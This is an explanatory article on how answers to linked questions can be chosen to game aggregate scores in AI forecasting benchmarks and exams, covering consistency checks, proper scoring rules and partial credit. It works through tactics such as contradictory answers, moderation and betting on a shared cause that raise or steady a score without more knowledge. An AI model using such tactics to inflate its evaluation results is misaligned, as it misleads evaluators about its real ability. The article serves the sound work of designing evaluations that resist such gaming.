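# Hedging across linked questions to game aggregate evaluation scores

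## Linked questions and the ways a system can spread its answers

Hedging across linked questions means choosing answers to several related questions for their combined effect on a total score, instead of answering each one as accurately as possible. It matters in AI evaluation because researchers usually put hundreds of questions to a system and combine the marks into a single score. A system can sometimes raise that score, or make it more or less predictable, without any more knowledge of the subject. Most examples come from forecasting, where researchers ask large language models (the text-producing programs behind chatbots) for the probabilities of future events.

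Questions are linked when their answers constrain each other logically or their outcomes depend on a common cause. For example, if exactly one of two candidates, A and B, will win an election, then "Will A win?" and "Will B win?" are logically linked because one answer must be yes and the other no.

Causal links between questions are looser than logical ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster in September 2024 who faces questions about American politics in 2025, such as whether the government will resume collecting student loan payments. The answers to that question and to one about, say, import tariffs both depend heavily on who wins the 2024 presidential election, even though the two questions are not logically linked.

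### Single questions, joint probabilities and coherence

A single-question probability is the probability of one event taken alone. A joint probability is the probability that several events all happen, and it can't be calculated from the single-question probabilities alone. Suppose candidate A has a 60% chance of beating candidate B, and each of two policies has a 90% chance of becoming law if A wins and a 10% chance if B wins. Each policy then has a 58% chance of becoming law. If the policies were independent, the probability that both pass would be 0.58 × 0.58, or about 34%. Because both depend on who wins, it is actually 49%. A forecaster who reports 58% for each policy gives the correct single-question probabilities but leaves out the link between them.

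Probabilities are coherent when a single probability distribution over the possible outcomes could produce them. Giving candidates A and B 60% each is incoherent if exactly one of them must win, because their chances have to add up to 100%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same example, with both major American parties at 60% to win the presidency, to introduce arbitrage profit. This is the gain a bettor could guarantee by trading at the system's stated probabilities. If each probability is the price of a ticket that pays $1 when that candidate wins, the bettor can sell the system both tickets for $1.20, pay out $1 on the winning ticket, and keep 20 cents. Coherent probabilities leave an arbitrage profit of zero, but they can still be badly wrong. Giving A 99% and B 1% is coherent even if A has almost no chance of winning.

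A consistency check is a set of linked questions and the rule that coherent answers to them must satisfy. For the two candidates, the rule is that the probabilities sum to 100%. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives a different rule, that a candidate can't be more likely to win by at least 5% of the vote than by at least 1%, because anyone who wins by at least 5% has also won by at least 1%.

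### From many marks to one number

An aggregate score is a single result computed from the scores on many questions, such as an average, a pass or a rank. Some evaluators mark each answer right or wrong. Those who collect probabilities mostly use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and a forecaster who always answers 50% always scores 0.25. The log score is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, and higher is better.

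Both are strictly proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting its true belief. Some plausible scores lack this property. For example, if the score equals the probability given to the actual outcome, a forecaster that believes an outcome is 60% likely gets the best expected score by reporting 100%.

The way evaluators combine the marks can change the incentives again. A winner-take-all contest or leaderboard rewards only the highest total, so a system that comes second with an excellent forecast gets no reward. All-or-nothing group credit gives a mark only if the system answers every question in a linked group correctly, so answering "yes" for both candidates gets no mark.

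Rescaling an average score can change which forecasts it rewards. In March 2026 the organisers of ForecastBench, an ongoing benchmark for AI forecasters, began to publish the "Brier Index", defined as (1 − √average Brier score) × 100%. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, first wrote that the index was strictly proper, then withdrew the claim after readers objected. With a single question, the index depends on the distance between forecast and outcome, so the best report is 0% or 100%. With ten independent questions, each with a true probability of 70%, they found that the best report is very close to 70%.

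Independence does the work there. The two-candidate pair behaves like one question: a forecaster who gives A a 60% chance expects an index of 52 from reporting 60% and 40%, and an index of 60 from declaring A certain. (The order of the leaderboard stays the same, because the organisers take the square root only after averaging.)

### Three behaviours in one election

People use "hedging" and "gambling" for at least three behaviours, which affect a total score differently. The forecaster who believes that A has a 60% chance again serves as the example.

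Inconsistent hedging means giving linked questions answers that cannot all be true, so that some are sure to be marked right. With right-or-wrong marking, the straightforward answers are "yes" for A and "no" for B. They earn full marks 60% of the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 60%. Answering "yes" to both earns half marks every time, which lowers the forecaster's average by ten percentage points but removes all the risk. If the race were even, hedging this way would not lower the average.

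Moderation means reporting probabilities closer to 50% than the forecaster believes, to make the total score vary less. The answers stay coherent but understate the forecaster's confidence. Shared-cause betting makes the total score vary more. The forecaster treats one outcome of a common cause as certain and answers every dependent question accordingly, and these answers are also coherent. The table gives the average Brier score over the two questions, where a 60%/60% report is the probability equivalent of answering "yes" to both.

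| Report for A / B | Behaviour | Score if A wins | Score if B wins | Expected score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | True belief | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 60% / 60% | Inconsistent hedging | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 55% / 45% | Moderation | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| 50% / 50% | Complete moderation | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 100% / 0% | Shared-cause betting | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

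Moderating the answers halfway to 50% halves the spread and worsens the expected score by only 0.0025, which is too small to show after rounding. Under this score, the contradictory answers 60%/60% do worse than 50%/50% whoever wins, as a general theorem about proper scoring implies. The bet on A has by far the worst expected score but a 60% chance of a perfect one.

With only two questions, the bet looks like plain overconfidence. Its effect on an aggregate score is clearer with a long list of policies, each with a 90% chance if A wins and a 10% chance if B wins, as before. An honest forecaster reports 58% for each policy and averages about 0.19 if A wins and 0.32 if B wins. A forecaster who bets on A reports 90% for each and averages 0.09 if A wins and 0.73 if B wins. Adding more policies does not bring those last two scores closer together, because every question depends on the same election.

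None of these patterns reveals a motive by itself. Developers usually query a forecasting system on each question separately, as Yuan and colleagues point out, so it can contradict itself without any plan to collect half marks. Caution at the extremes can also be an innocent response to marking errors. In a toy model in *Pitfalls*, Paleka and colleagues assume that true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that markers record a fixed share η of outcomes the wrong way round. Under the log score, a forecaster then does better by keeping its forecasts between 2η/(1 + 2η) and 1/(1 + 2η). If 5% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, that range is about 9% to 91%.

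A system can hedge across linked questions even when every answer is clear, and the hedge is visible only when someone reads two of the answers together. This differs from hedging in the everyday sense, such as writing that A "may well win", where a marker has to decide what a single vague answer means.

### Where the idea comes from

In the 1930s, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti treated a probability as the price at which a person would take either side of a bet. He called a set of these prices coherent if no combination of bets could guarantee that person a loss. Forecasting tournaments later made scoring probabilities competitive, which gave contestants a reason to care about rank. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who structured the answers "to maximize my probability of winning" rather than to get each one right.

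Another reason consistency became a test for AI systems is that sometimes nobody can check the answers. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed looking for contradictions in such cases. If a system gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup, it has to give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives a lower number, an evaluator knows before the tournament that at least one of the forecasts is wrong, though not which.

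The evaluator picks related inputs, works out how their true answers must be related, and searches for outputs that break that relation. Researchers tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any human. Rotating or mirroring a position should not affect the engine's estimate of the winning chances, but in rare cases it moved the estimate by as much as 69%. Passing such a test proves much less than failing it, because a system can be consistently wrong.

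Paleka and colleagues then replaced the 2023 work's separate measures with arbitrage profit, so that an evaluator can add up violations of different rules in one unit.

### How common linked questions are

*ForecastBench* contains many linked questions. In its original design (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), each round had 1,000 questions, 500 of which were combination questions. A combination question pairs two ordinary questions and requires probabilities for both events happening, only the first, only the second, and neither. The two ordinary questions also appeared separately in the same round. Questions built from data series, such as share prices or counts of protests, had eight resolution dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

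One pair of data-series questions therefore led to 8 + 8 + 32 = 48 forecasts. At each date, the four combinations must sum to 100% and also determine the two single-question probabilities. A coherent forecaster can therefore freely choose only three of the six numbers at each date, and half of the 48 forecasts follow from the other half.

The organisers have since changed the format. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes the October 2025 version, which has 250 questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and 250 from data series. The paper does not mention combination questions. The organisers average each group separately and weight the two averages equally. The eight dates remain. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) counts up to eight forecasts per data-series question in August 2026, or as many as 2,000 forecasts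 from 250 questions.

The equal weighting makes some linked questions count more than others. By Dominus's count, the superforecasters' score was based on 57 resolved market questions and 521 data-series questions, so each market question affected their total about nine times as much as each data-series question. Two market questions about the same election could therefore affect the total more than a whole series of questions about share prices.

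Templates produce many of the links. Paleka and colleagues list the ones they found in *Pitfalls*, and several create logical constraints that are easy to miss:

- For a given country and type of event, one conflict template concerns whether the coming count will exceed the recent average. Another concerns whether it will exceed ten times one more than that average. The larger jump implies the smaller one.
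- A medical template concerns whether a vaccine for some disease will exist by a given date. Over the eight dates the probability can rise but never fall.

Questions from other templates are linked by a shared cause instead. The weather questions all concern whether a French station will be warmer on a later date than on the day the forecasts are due, and one hot spell can settle dozens of them. The stock questions concern whether a share will close higher than it did on the due date, and a market crash would make most of the answers "no". Conflict questions made up 3,220 of the 6,435 in the original question bank, but the organisers drew equal numbers from each source, so no single round was half conflict questions.

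The yes-or-no format creates more linked questions, because a race with five candidates can enter only as separate questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects to the format for a different reason in its critique *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, arguing that clients usually need a whole distribution. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced quantile questions for the autumn in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Answers to those questions are also linked, because a forecaster's 90th percentile for a quantity cannot be below the 50th.

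Kučinskas and colleagues accept that many forecasting questions are not independent, but argue that ForecastBench covers enough subjects and time spans to contain, in effect, many independent questions. This is plausible for questions from different sources, but much less so for questions from the same source. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the scores on 250 questions makes their average vary about as much as the average of ten independent questions.

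## When right-or-wrong marking rewards contradictory answers

If each question carries its own mark, the expected total score is the sum of the chances that each answer is right. Links between questions change how much the total varies but not its expected value, which makes the incentives fairly easy to work out.

In the two-candidate election, where A has a 60% chance, the consistent answers ("yes" for A and "no" for B) score 2 if A wins and 0 if B wins, for an average of 1.2. Answering "yes" to both or "no" to both always scores 1.

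### Average and spread

This follows from linearity of expectation, the rule that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, whether or not the parts are related. "Yes" for A has a 60% chance of being right, and so does "no" for B, so the average total is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. It would still be 1.2 if A and B were standing in unrelated elections. To get the highest average total, a system only has to give the likelier answer to each question, without considering the others.

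The same result appears in research on programs that attach several labels to one item, such as topics to a news story. *On Aggregation in Ensembles of Multilabel Classifiers* (2020) explains that a program can get as many labels right as possible by considering each label's probability separately, even when the labels depend on each other. The program has to account for those links only if the whole set is marked as right or wrong together.

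The spread of the total score does depend on how the questions are linked. Each answer with a 60% chance of being right has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. For two unrelated questions, the variances add up to 0.48. Consistent answers about a single election are right or wrong together, which doubles the variance to 0.96. With "yes" to both, exactly one answer is always right, so the variance is zero.

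| Answers | Chance of 0 marks | Chance of 1 mark | Chance of 2 marks | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" for A, "no" for B, same election | 40% | 0% | 60% | 1.2 | 0.96 |
| "Yes" for A, "no" for B, unrelated elections | 16% | 48% | 36% | 1.2 | 0.48 |
| "Yes" to both, same election | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 |

A system that aims only to maximize its average score therefore has no reason to contradict itself here. Any reason to aim for a steadier score has to come from something else, such as a pass mark, a ranking or risk aversion.

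### How a pass mark changes the incentive

Suppose an evaluation contains 20 such pairs, from 20 unrelated elections, each with a 60% favourite, and a system needs 20 of the 40 marks to pass. If the system contradicts itself by answering "yes" to everything, it gets exactly one question right in every pair, so it always scores 20 and passes. If it answers consistently, backing the favourite in each pair, it averages 24 marks but passes only when at least 10 of the 20 favourites win, which has a probability of 0.87.

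This advantage disappears when the pass mark is above 50%. At 60%, the consistent system needs 12 of its 20 favourites to win and passes with probability 0.60, while the contradictory system never passes. Asking more questions also makes the advantage very small, because with 100 independent pairs the consistent system reaches 50% about 98% of the time. Better knowledge has the same effect. If each favourite has an 80% chance of winning, the consistent system almost never falls below 50%, even with 20 pairs.

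Shared causes have the opposite effect. If all 20 pairs depended on the same event with a 60% chance of happening, consistent answers would score either 40 or 0, and the chance of passing would drop to 60% no matter how many pairs the evaluator added.

A system can also guarantee a pass by contradicting itself on only some pairs. If the pass mark were 45%, or 18 marks, it could give contradictory answers to 18 pairs and back the favourite in the other two. It would pass even if both favourites lost, and it would average 20.4 marks, compared with 20 if it contradicted itself on every pair. An evaluator who looked only for systems that contradict themselves on every pair would miss it.

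Some exams combine partial credit with a pass mark this low. *Past and future of an IMI-PharmaTrain (IMI-PhT)-initiated multinational pharmaceutical medicine course* describes exams at Semmelweis University in Hungary in which students judged five statements per question. Five right answers earned a full mark, four earned 0.75, three earned 0.5 and fewer earned nothing. Students needed half the available marks to pass. If a question had contained two contradictory pairs and one statement the student knew, the student could have guaranteed three right answers, and so exactly the pass mark, without knowing anything about the pairs. The course avoided this problem by using unrelated statements.

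### When contradiction wins on average

With more than two options, contradictory answers can also have the higher average score, so the marking can reward them even without a pass mark. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win, with chances of 40%, 35% and 25%, and the evaluator asks about each one separately. Each candidate is more likely to lose than to win, so "no" is the better answer to each question. Answering "no" to all three always scores exactly 2.

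The best consistent answer is "yes" for the 40% candidate and "no" for the others. It scores 3 if that candidate wins. Otherwise, the "yes" and the "no" for the actual winner are both wrong, and it scores 1. The average is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8. So the contradictory answers score higher on average, and their score never varies.

When exactly one of *k* options must happen, answering "no" to all of them scores *k* − 1. Answering "yes" only to the favourite, which has probability *p*, scores *k* − 2 + 2*p* on average. The contradictory answers therefore score higher by 1 − 2*p* on average when every option has less than a 50% chance. With two options, the favourite always has at least a 50% chance, which is why the two-candidate example needed a pass mark to make contradiction attractive.

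With 100 candidates, answering "no" for every one scores 99%. A forecaster who correctly identifies the favourite, who has a 10% chance of winning, and answers "yes" for that candidate only averages 98.2%. A forecaster who knows the winner for certain scores 100%, just one percentage point more than answering "no" every time.

### Contradiction without a strategy

A system can end up with these answers without planning to, simply by answering each question according to that question's odds. Each "no" is honest on its own, because each candidate is likely to lose. Philosophers have discussed the same problem since Henry Kyburg described the lottery paradox in 1961. In the paradox, it seems reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose, while knowing that one will win.

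The evaluator can also create the contradiction. Paleka and colleagues define forecasting accuracy by counting a probability of 50% or more as "yes" and anything lower as "no". If a system gives the three candidates coherent probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, this conversion produces "no" for all three, although one of them must win. In a two-candidate race, it turns 50% and 50% into "yes" for both.

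Converting probabilities to yes-or-no answers also discards most of what the forecaster knew. Paleka and colleagues use an imagined papal election with 100 cardinals to make a point about calibration. One forecaster gives every cardinal 1%, and another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecast is clearly more useful, but both become "no" to all 100 questions and score 99% accuracy. Paleka and colleagues conclude that accuracy may serve as a sanity check on yes-or-no questions but never as the main measure. A strictly proper score would distinguish between the two forecasts.

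Many forecasting questions come from prediction markets, which often use this format. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes that the trading platforms Kalshi and Polymarket divide a quantity into exclusive ranges and let people bet on each range as a separate yes-or-no event. If there are ten ranges and the most likely one has a 30% chance, answering "no" to all ten scores 90%, while answering "yes" only to the most likely one scores 86% on average. Prophet Arena, the live forecasting benchmark that *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) introduced, likewise divides each event into one or more yes-or-no markets.

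The score for giving the same answer to every question depends on the mix of questions. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested models on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. For the roughly 1,500 that resolved from mid-2025 onwards, they report a Brier score of 0.216 for always forecasting the overall frequency of "yes". This implies that one of the two answers was right about 68% of the time, so a program could reach 68% accuracy by always giving that answer, without reading a question. Its answers need not contradict each other. Li and colleagues drew their questions from more than 600,000 markets, and if a sample contains only one of ten related ranges, "no" is a good answer. Answering "no" every time leads to a contradiction only when the related ranges are in the same test.

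People also give incompatible answers for reasons unrelated to scores. Hildenbrand and Wiley (2025), in *Supporting comprehension*, describe a tendency to mark statements true more often than false. One explanation is that people accept statements automatically and need extra effort to reject them. This tendency would produce "yes" to both candidates, the same answers a deliberate hedge would give.

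### Partial credit in educational tests

Teachers have long used multiple true-false items, which resemble groups of linked questions. Each item has an opening question followed by several statements, and the student marks each statement true or false. The teacher then has to decide how much credit to give a partly correct set of answers.

That decision can double a score. Couch, Hubbard and Brassil (2018), in *Multiple–True–False Questions Reveal the Limits of the Multiple–Choice Format*, gave similar groups of biology students the same 36 questions in two formats. Each question had four options, only one of them correct. Students got 67% right in the ordinary multiple-choice format. When they had to judge every option separately, they judged all four correctly on only 36% of the questions, but they averaged 72% when each correct judgement earned a quarter of a mark.

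Part of the gap between 67% and 36% comes from guessing, since someone guessing at random picks the right option one time in four but gets four true-false judgements right only one time in sixteen. The students also had misconceptions. They marked the correct statement true 81% of the time and the most tempting wrong statement true 39% of the time.

Only one of the four statements in each of these questions was true, so a student who marked them all false would have scored 75% under partial credit, above the class average. Couch and colleagues guarded against this by including other questions with two or three true statements, so marking everything false would have gained nothing over the whole exam. Partial credit still helped weaker students the most. A question that 48% of students got right as multiple choice had an average score of 63% as true-false, while one that 93% got right averaged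 83%.

The options in that experiment could be judged independently, so a student who marked two of them true was wrong about the biology but had not contradicted themselves. When options exclude each other, Couch and colleagues recommend ordinary multiple choice, which lets a student choose only one. They also cite interviews suggesting that students may not see their contradictory answers as illogical, sometimes because they have misunderstood a statement.

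In *Use of Multiple-Select Multiple-Choice Items in a Dental Undergraduate Curriculum*, Kanzow, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) applied dozens of published scoring methods to the same 828 responses to 18 multiple true-false items from German dental exams. The average score per item was 0.51 with all-or-nothing marking, 0.68 with half-point marking, and 0.86 with equal credit for every correct judgement. *The Relation Between Students’ Theoretical Knowledge and Practical Skills in Endodontics* defines half-point marking as giving half a mark for exactly one mistake and nothing for more. The pass mark in the dental exams was 60%, so the same average performance would fail under all-or-nothing marking and pass under the other two methods.

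Kanzow and colleagues list mutually exclusive statements among the cues that item writers should avoid, along with grammatical hints and words like "always". Half of the 18 items contained at least one cue. When each judgement earned equal credit, students scored 0.91 on those items and 0.84 on the rest. The difference is consistent with the idea that links between statements help people who don't know the answer, but it is weak evidence because the comparison combines all kinds of cue and uses very few items.

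Examiners have not settled on one marking method. *Use of Multiple-Choice Items in Summative Examinations*, a survey of German dental schools, found both partial credit and all-or-nothing marking in use for items with several answers. Couch and colleagues argue that all-or-nothing marking discards information and makes tests less reliable, but *A Brief Report on a Comparison of Six Scoring Methods* (1993) found no statistically significant difference in reliability among the methods it compared, so examiners cannot choose a method on reliability alone.

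### AI benchmarks that give partial credit

Most multiple-choice benchmarks for AI ask for one answer per question and count how many are right, so a model can't contradict itself within a question. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applied other marking methods from education to 31 language models. In one, the model lists the options it thinks are wrong and earns part of the mark for each wrong option it lists. It scores zero on the question if it rules out the correct option, so it gains nothing by ruling out all of them. This method changed the models' ranking more than rewording the ordinary instructions did.

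*INS-ActBench* (2026), a test of actuarial skill, includes questions with several correct options. It compares exact-match marking with a rule that gives half credit for selecting only some of the correct options. Every model scored clearly higher under the half-credit rule, which the paper attributes mainly to models leaving out correct options and less to their choosing wrong ones. A system that selected only the options it was sure of would show the same pattern, although exact-match marking does not reward this caution.

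*Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents THPT-Ladder, the closest AI counterpart to the exam research, which is built from Vietnam's national school-leaving exams. Each true-false question has four statements, and getting none, one, two, three or four right earns 0, 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 or 1.00 marks. Each additional correct statement in a question adds more than the one before, so for the same average number of correct statements, spreading them less evenly across questions raises the average mark.

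Suppose the four statements form two pairs, with exactly one true statement in each pair, and a system cannot tell which. Contradictory answers always get two statements right and score 0.25. Guessing consistently within each pair also gets two right on average, but it averages 0.375 because it gets all four right a quarter of the time. Answering each statement by a separate coin flip averages 0.306.

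This marking also reduces, but does not remove, the incentive to answer "false" to every statement when exactly one is true. The table compares this marking with two others for the same four statements. *Measurement precision at the cut score in medical multiple choice exams* analysed 2016 exams in which Swiss medical schools used the half-point version.

| Marking of four statements, one of them true | "False" to all | Choosing a statement with a 40% chance | Chance above which choosing one pays |
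|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of a mark per correct judgement | 0.75 | 0.70 | 50% |
| Half a mark for three right, full mark for four | 0.50 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Vietnamese scale | 0.50 | 0.55 | 33% |

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight models. Claude Opus 5 judged 97.3% of statements correctly and earned 0.949 marks per question, while the weakest model, InternVL3.5-8B, judged 75.6% correctly and earned 0.597. Small differences in marks affected how models compared with students. Qwen3.5-27B earned 0.042 marks less per question than it would have if each correctly judged statement earned a quarter of a mark, and on the 2025 history exam this lowered it from the 90th to the 77th percentile of 481,293 candidates.

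These results show how each model's mistakes were distributed across questions, but not whether its answers contradicted each other. On the 2026 biology exam, Qwen3.5-27B and a fixed pattern of answers chosen without reading the questions each got 11 of 16 statements right. The model got 3, 2, 3 and 3 statements right on the four questions and earned 1.75 marks. The fixed pattern got 2, 4, 1 and 4 right and earned 2.35 marks.

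## Why proper scoring of probabilities removes the gain from contradiction

Under right-or-wrong marking, contradictory answers can make a total steadier and sometimes higher. They lose both advantages if the system reports probabilities and the evaluator adds up a strictly proper score over all the questions. For any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set then gets a better total however the questions resolve.

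De Finetti proved this for the Brier score. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved it for every strictly proper score that is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in a forecast never makes the score jump. Their theorem has two parts:

- If a set of forecasts is incoherent, some coherent set gets a strictly better total in every possible outcome.
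- If a set of forecasts is coherent, no other set does at least as well in every possible outcome.

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score in 1950 to stop weather forecasters from gaming their ratings, a practice he called "hedging" or "playing the system". Norton (2017), in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, retells one of Brier's examples, in which a forecaster had to give a single temperature. The forecaster's best choice was the most probable temperature if the rating counted exact hits, but the median if it used the average absolute error.

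### What a contradiction costs

In the two-candidate election, forecasts of 60% for both A and B give a total Brier penalty of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whoever wins. Coherent forecasts of 50% for each also guarantee a fixed penalty, but a lower one, 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. A system therefore gains nothing by contradicting itself to make its score certain.

Guaranteeing a score still raises the average penalty. A forecaster who believes that A has a 60% chance of winning, and reports 60% for A and 40% for B, receives a total penalty of 0.32 if A wins and 0.72 if B wins, or 0.48 on average. Reporting 50% for both guarantees a penalty of 0.50, which is 0.02 higher. If the favourite's chance is *p*, the difference is 2(*p* − ½)², which is almost nothing in a close race but 0.32 when the favourite has a 90% chance. The theorem removes the reason for inconsistent hedging, but a risk-averse system can still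 moderate its answers.

In this example, the honest forecasts score better than 60%/60% only on average, because they score worse if B wins. Forecasts of 50%/50% score better than 60%/60% whether A or B wins.

In the three-candidate race, with chances of 40%, 35% and 25%, answering "no" to all three had a higher average score under right-or-wrong marking than any consistent set of yes-or-no answers. As probabilities, those answers are 0%, 0% and 0%, which always receive a total Brier penalty of 1. Giving each candidate one third always receives a penalty of 0.67, and the honest forecasts receive 0.655 on average. This improvement requires letting the system give answers between 0% and 100%. If it can only answer 0% or 100%, the Brier penalty just counts wrong answers, and "no" to all three is the best choice again.

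Small contradictions barely worsen the score. If the forecasts for A and B add up to *S* instead of 1, moving both by the same amount until they add up to 1 lowers their combined penalty by (*S* − 1)²/2. Giving both candidates 53% instead of 50% therefore adds less than 0.002 to the penalty, which would be very hard to notice in an average over hundreds of questions.

Predd and colleagues use the example of nested events, where one event can happen only if the other does. Winning by at least 5%, for instance, requires winning by at least 1%. A forecaster who gives the larger margin 60% and the smaller margin 90% is coherent, while one who gives them 95% and 55% is not. The table shows the Brier penalties for both pairs of forecasts and for 75% and 75%, the coherent pair closest to the incoherent one.

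| What happens | 60% / 90% | 95% / 55% | 75% / 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins by at least 5% | 0.17 | 0.205 | 0.125 |
| Wins by at least 1% but less than 5% | 0.37 | 1.105 | 0.625 |
| Does not win by 1% | 1.17 | 1.205 | 1.125 |
| Wins by at least 5% but not by 1% (impossible) | 0.97 | 0.305 | 0.625 |

Both coherent pairs score better than the incoherent pair in every possible outcome. The incoherent pair scores better only in the last row, which is impossible. Neither coherent pair beats the other in every outcome, so which of them is better depends on which outcome occurs.

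### The proof as geometry

The proof treats a set of forecasts as a point. With two questions, the point lies in a square whose sides run from 0 to 1, and each combination of answers is a corner. In the two-candidate election, only the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1) are possible. With more questions, the square becomes a cube or its higher-dimensional equivalent.

A coherent forecast is an average of the possible corners, weighted by the probability of each outcome. The set of all coherent forecasts is the convex hull of the possible corners, which is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them. This is the straight line between (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the two candidates, and a triangle for the nested events.

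The total Brier penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the corner that represents what happened. Suppose a forecast *f* lies outside the hull, and let *g* be the nearest point in the hull. At *g*, the line back to *f* makes an angle of at least 90° with the line to any possible corner *v*. If the angle were smaller, moving slightly from *g* towards that corner would bring the point closer to *f*, so *g* would not have been the nearest point. The geometry of a triangle with such an angle then gives

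|*v* − *f*|² ≥ |*v* − *g*|² + |*f* − *g*|².

So *g* is closer than *f* to every possible corner, and its penalty is lower by at least |*f* − *g*|². For the incoherent pair in the table, this minimum reduction is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The actual reductions are 0.08, 0.48 and 0.08.

The other half of the theorem follows from strict properness. Coherent forecasts match some probability distribution over the outcomes, and a forecaster who believed that distribution would get the best expected total score only by reporting those forecasts. No other set of forecasts can therefore score at least as well in every outcome, because its expected total would then be at least as good.

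For other scores, Predd and colleagues replace the squared distance with a Bregman divergence, which measures how far a bowl-shaped function rises above its tangent. Each strictly proper score has its own divergence. The nearest point in the hull still has a lower penalty than the contradictory forecast at every possible corner. Under the log score, for example, the penalty is 1.427 for 60%/60% and 1.386 for 50%/50%, whoever wins, and it averages 1.346 for the honest 60%/40%. The log score needs an extra step in the proof because its penalty is infinite if an event happens that the forecaster gave zero probability.

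De Finetti also showed that forecasts allow an arbitrage profit exactly when some rival set of forecasts would get a better Brier score whatever happens (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2014, *Dominating Countably Many Forecasts*).

### Totals that are not simple sums

Evaluators can weight questions differently without losing the protection against gains from contradiction, as long as they fix the weights in advance. Predd and colleagues show that each question can even have its own strictly proper score. The unequal weights of market and data-series questions in ForecastBench are therefore not a problem in themselves.

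Rescaling the finished total does not help contradictory forecasts either. If a coherent set has a lower penalty in every outcome, the square root of its penalty is also lower, and it has at least as good a chance of reaching a pass mark or the top of a ranking. But rescaling can still reward dishonesty, as the Brier Index does when it favours declaring A certain, which is coherent but not what the forecaster believes.

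Contradiction again improves the aggregate score if the evaluator converts each question's strictly proper score into a right-or-wrong mark before adding up. Suppose the aggregate score is the number of questions on which a system beats 0.25, the Brier score for always answering 50%. A system that gives both candidates 60% beats 0.25 on exactly one question, whoever wins. A system that gives both 50% never beats it.

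Philosophers have since studied scores that grade a whole set of forecasts at once and need not be sums. Pettigrew (2021), in *Accuracy-first epistemology without additivity*, argued that the theorem also holds for these scores. Nielsen (2022), in *On the Best Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*, found several mistakes in Pettigrew's proof and gave a correct proof, and Alexander Pruss independently found another. The theorem still requires the score for the whole set to be strictly proper, or nearly so, and continuous for coherent forecasts. Marks for passing or for getting a whole group of questions right do not meet these conditions.

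When a strictly proper score is discontinuous, there may be no coherent forecast that beats a given incoherent one in every outcome. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, constructed a strictly proper score for two outcomes that jumps at a forecast of 50%. Higher is better under this score, and no coherent forecast gets more than about 0.71 in both outcomes. An evaluator could award an incoherent forecast 1.2 in both, and no coherent forecast would then beat it in both. A forecaster with coherent beliefs would still expect a higher score from reporting them honestly. The Brier and log scores have no such jump, so the problem mainly concerns people who invent their own scores.

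A homemade score can fail in simpler ways. Norton points out that the proof for the Brier score no longer works if the exponent changes from 2 to 2.01 or 1.99. If three candidates are equally likely and the penalty is the sum of the cubed errors, giving each candidate one third leads to a penalty of 0.370 whoever wins. Giving each 41% lowers the penalty to 0.343, although the forecasts add up to 123%. Norton argues from this sensitivity that the theorem cannot prove that rational beliefs must be probabilities, because the choice of score already assumes it. That objection matters less to an evaluator, who has already decided to ask for probabilities and needs a score that suits them.

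### Questions that drop out after the fact

The theorem assumes that the evaluator scores the same questions whatever happens. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that if the outcome affects how much a question counts, the best report is no longer the true probability. A forecaster does best by multiplying the probability of each outcome by the weight the question will receive if that outcome occurs, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. Dropping a question is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

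Suppose an evaluator keeps every question with the answer "yes" but only half of those with the answer "no". If candidate A has a true chance of 60% and candidate B has the other 40%, the best forecast is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4), or 75%, for A and 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6), or 57%, for B. These add up to 132%, so the selection rewards incoherent forecasts even under the Brier score.

This kind of selection happens in practice. Paleka and colleagues warn in *Pitfalls* that question sets written from old news reports lean towards events that happened, because journalists rarely report that nothing changed. They also found a question about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036 in a set of questions that had all resolved by January 2024. That question could resolve so early only as "yes", so a forecaster who knows that the set contains only resolved questions can safely answer 100%. At least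 3.8% of the questions in the set had resolved early.

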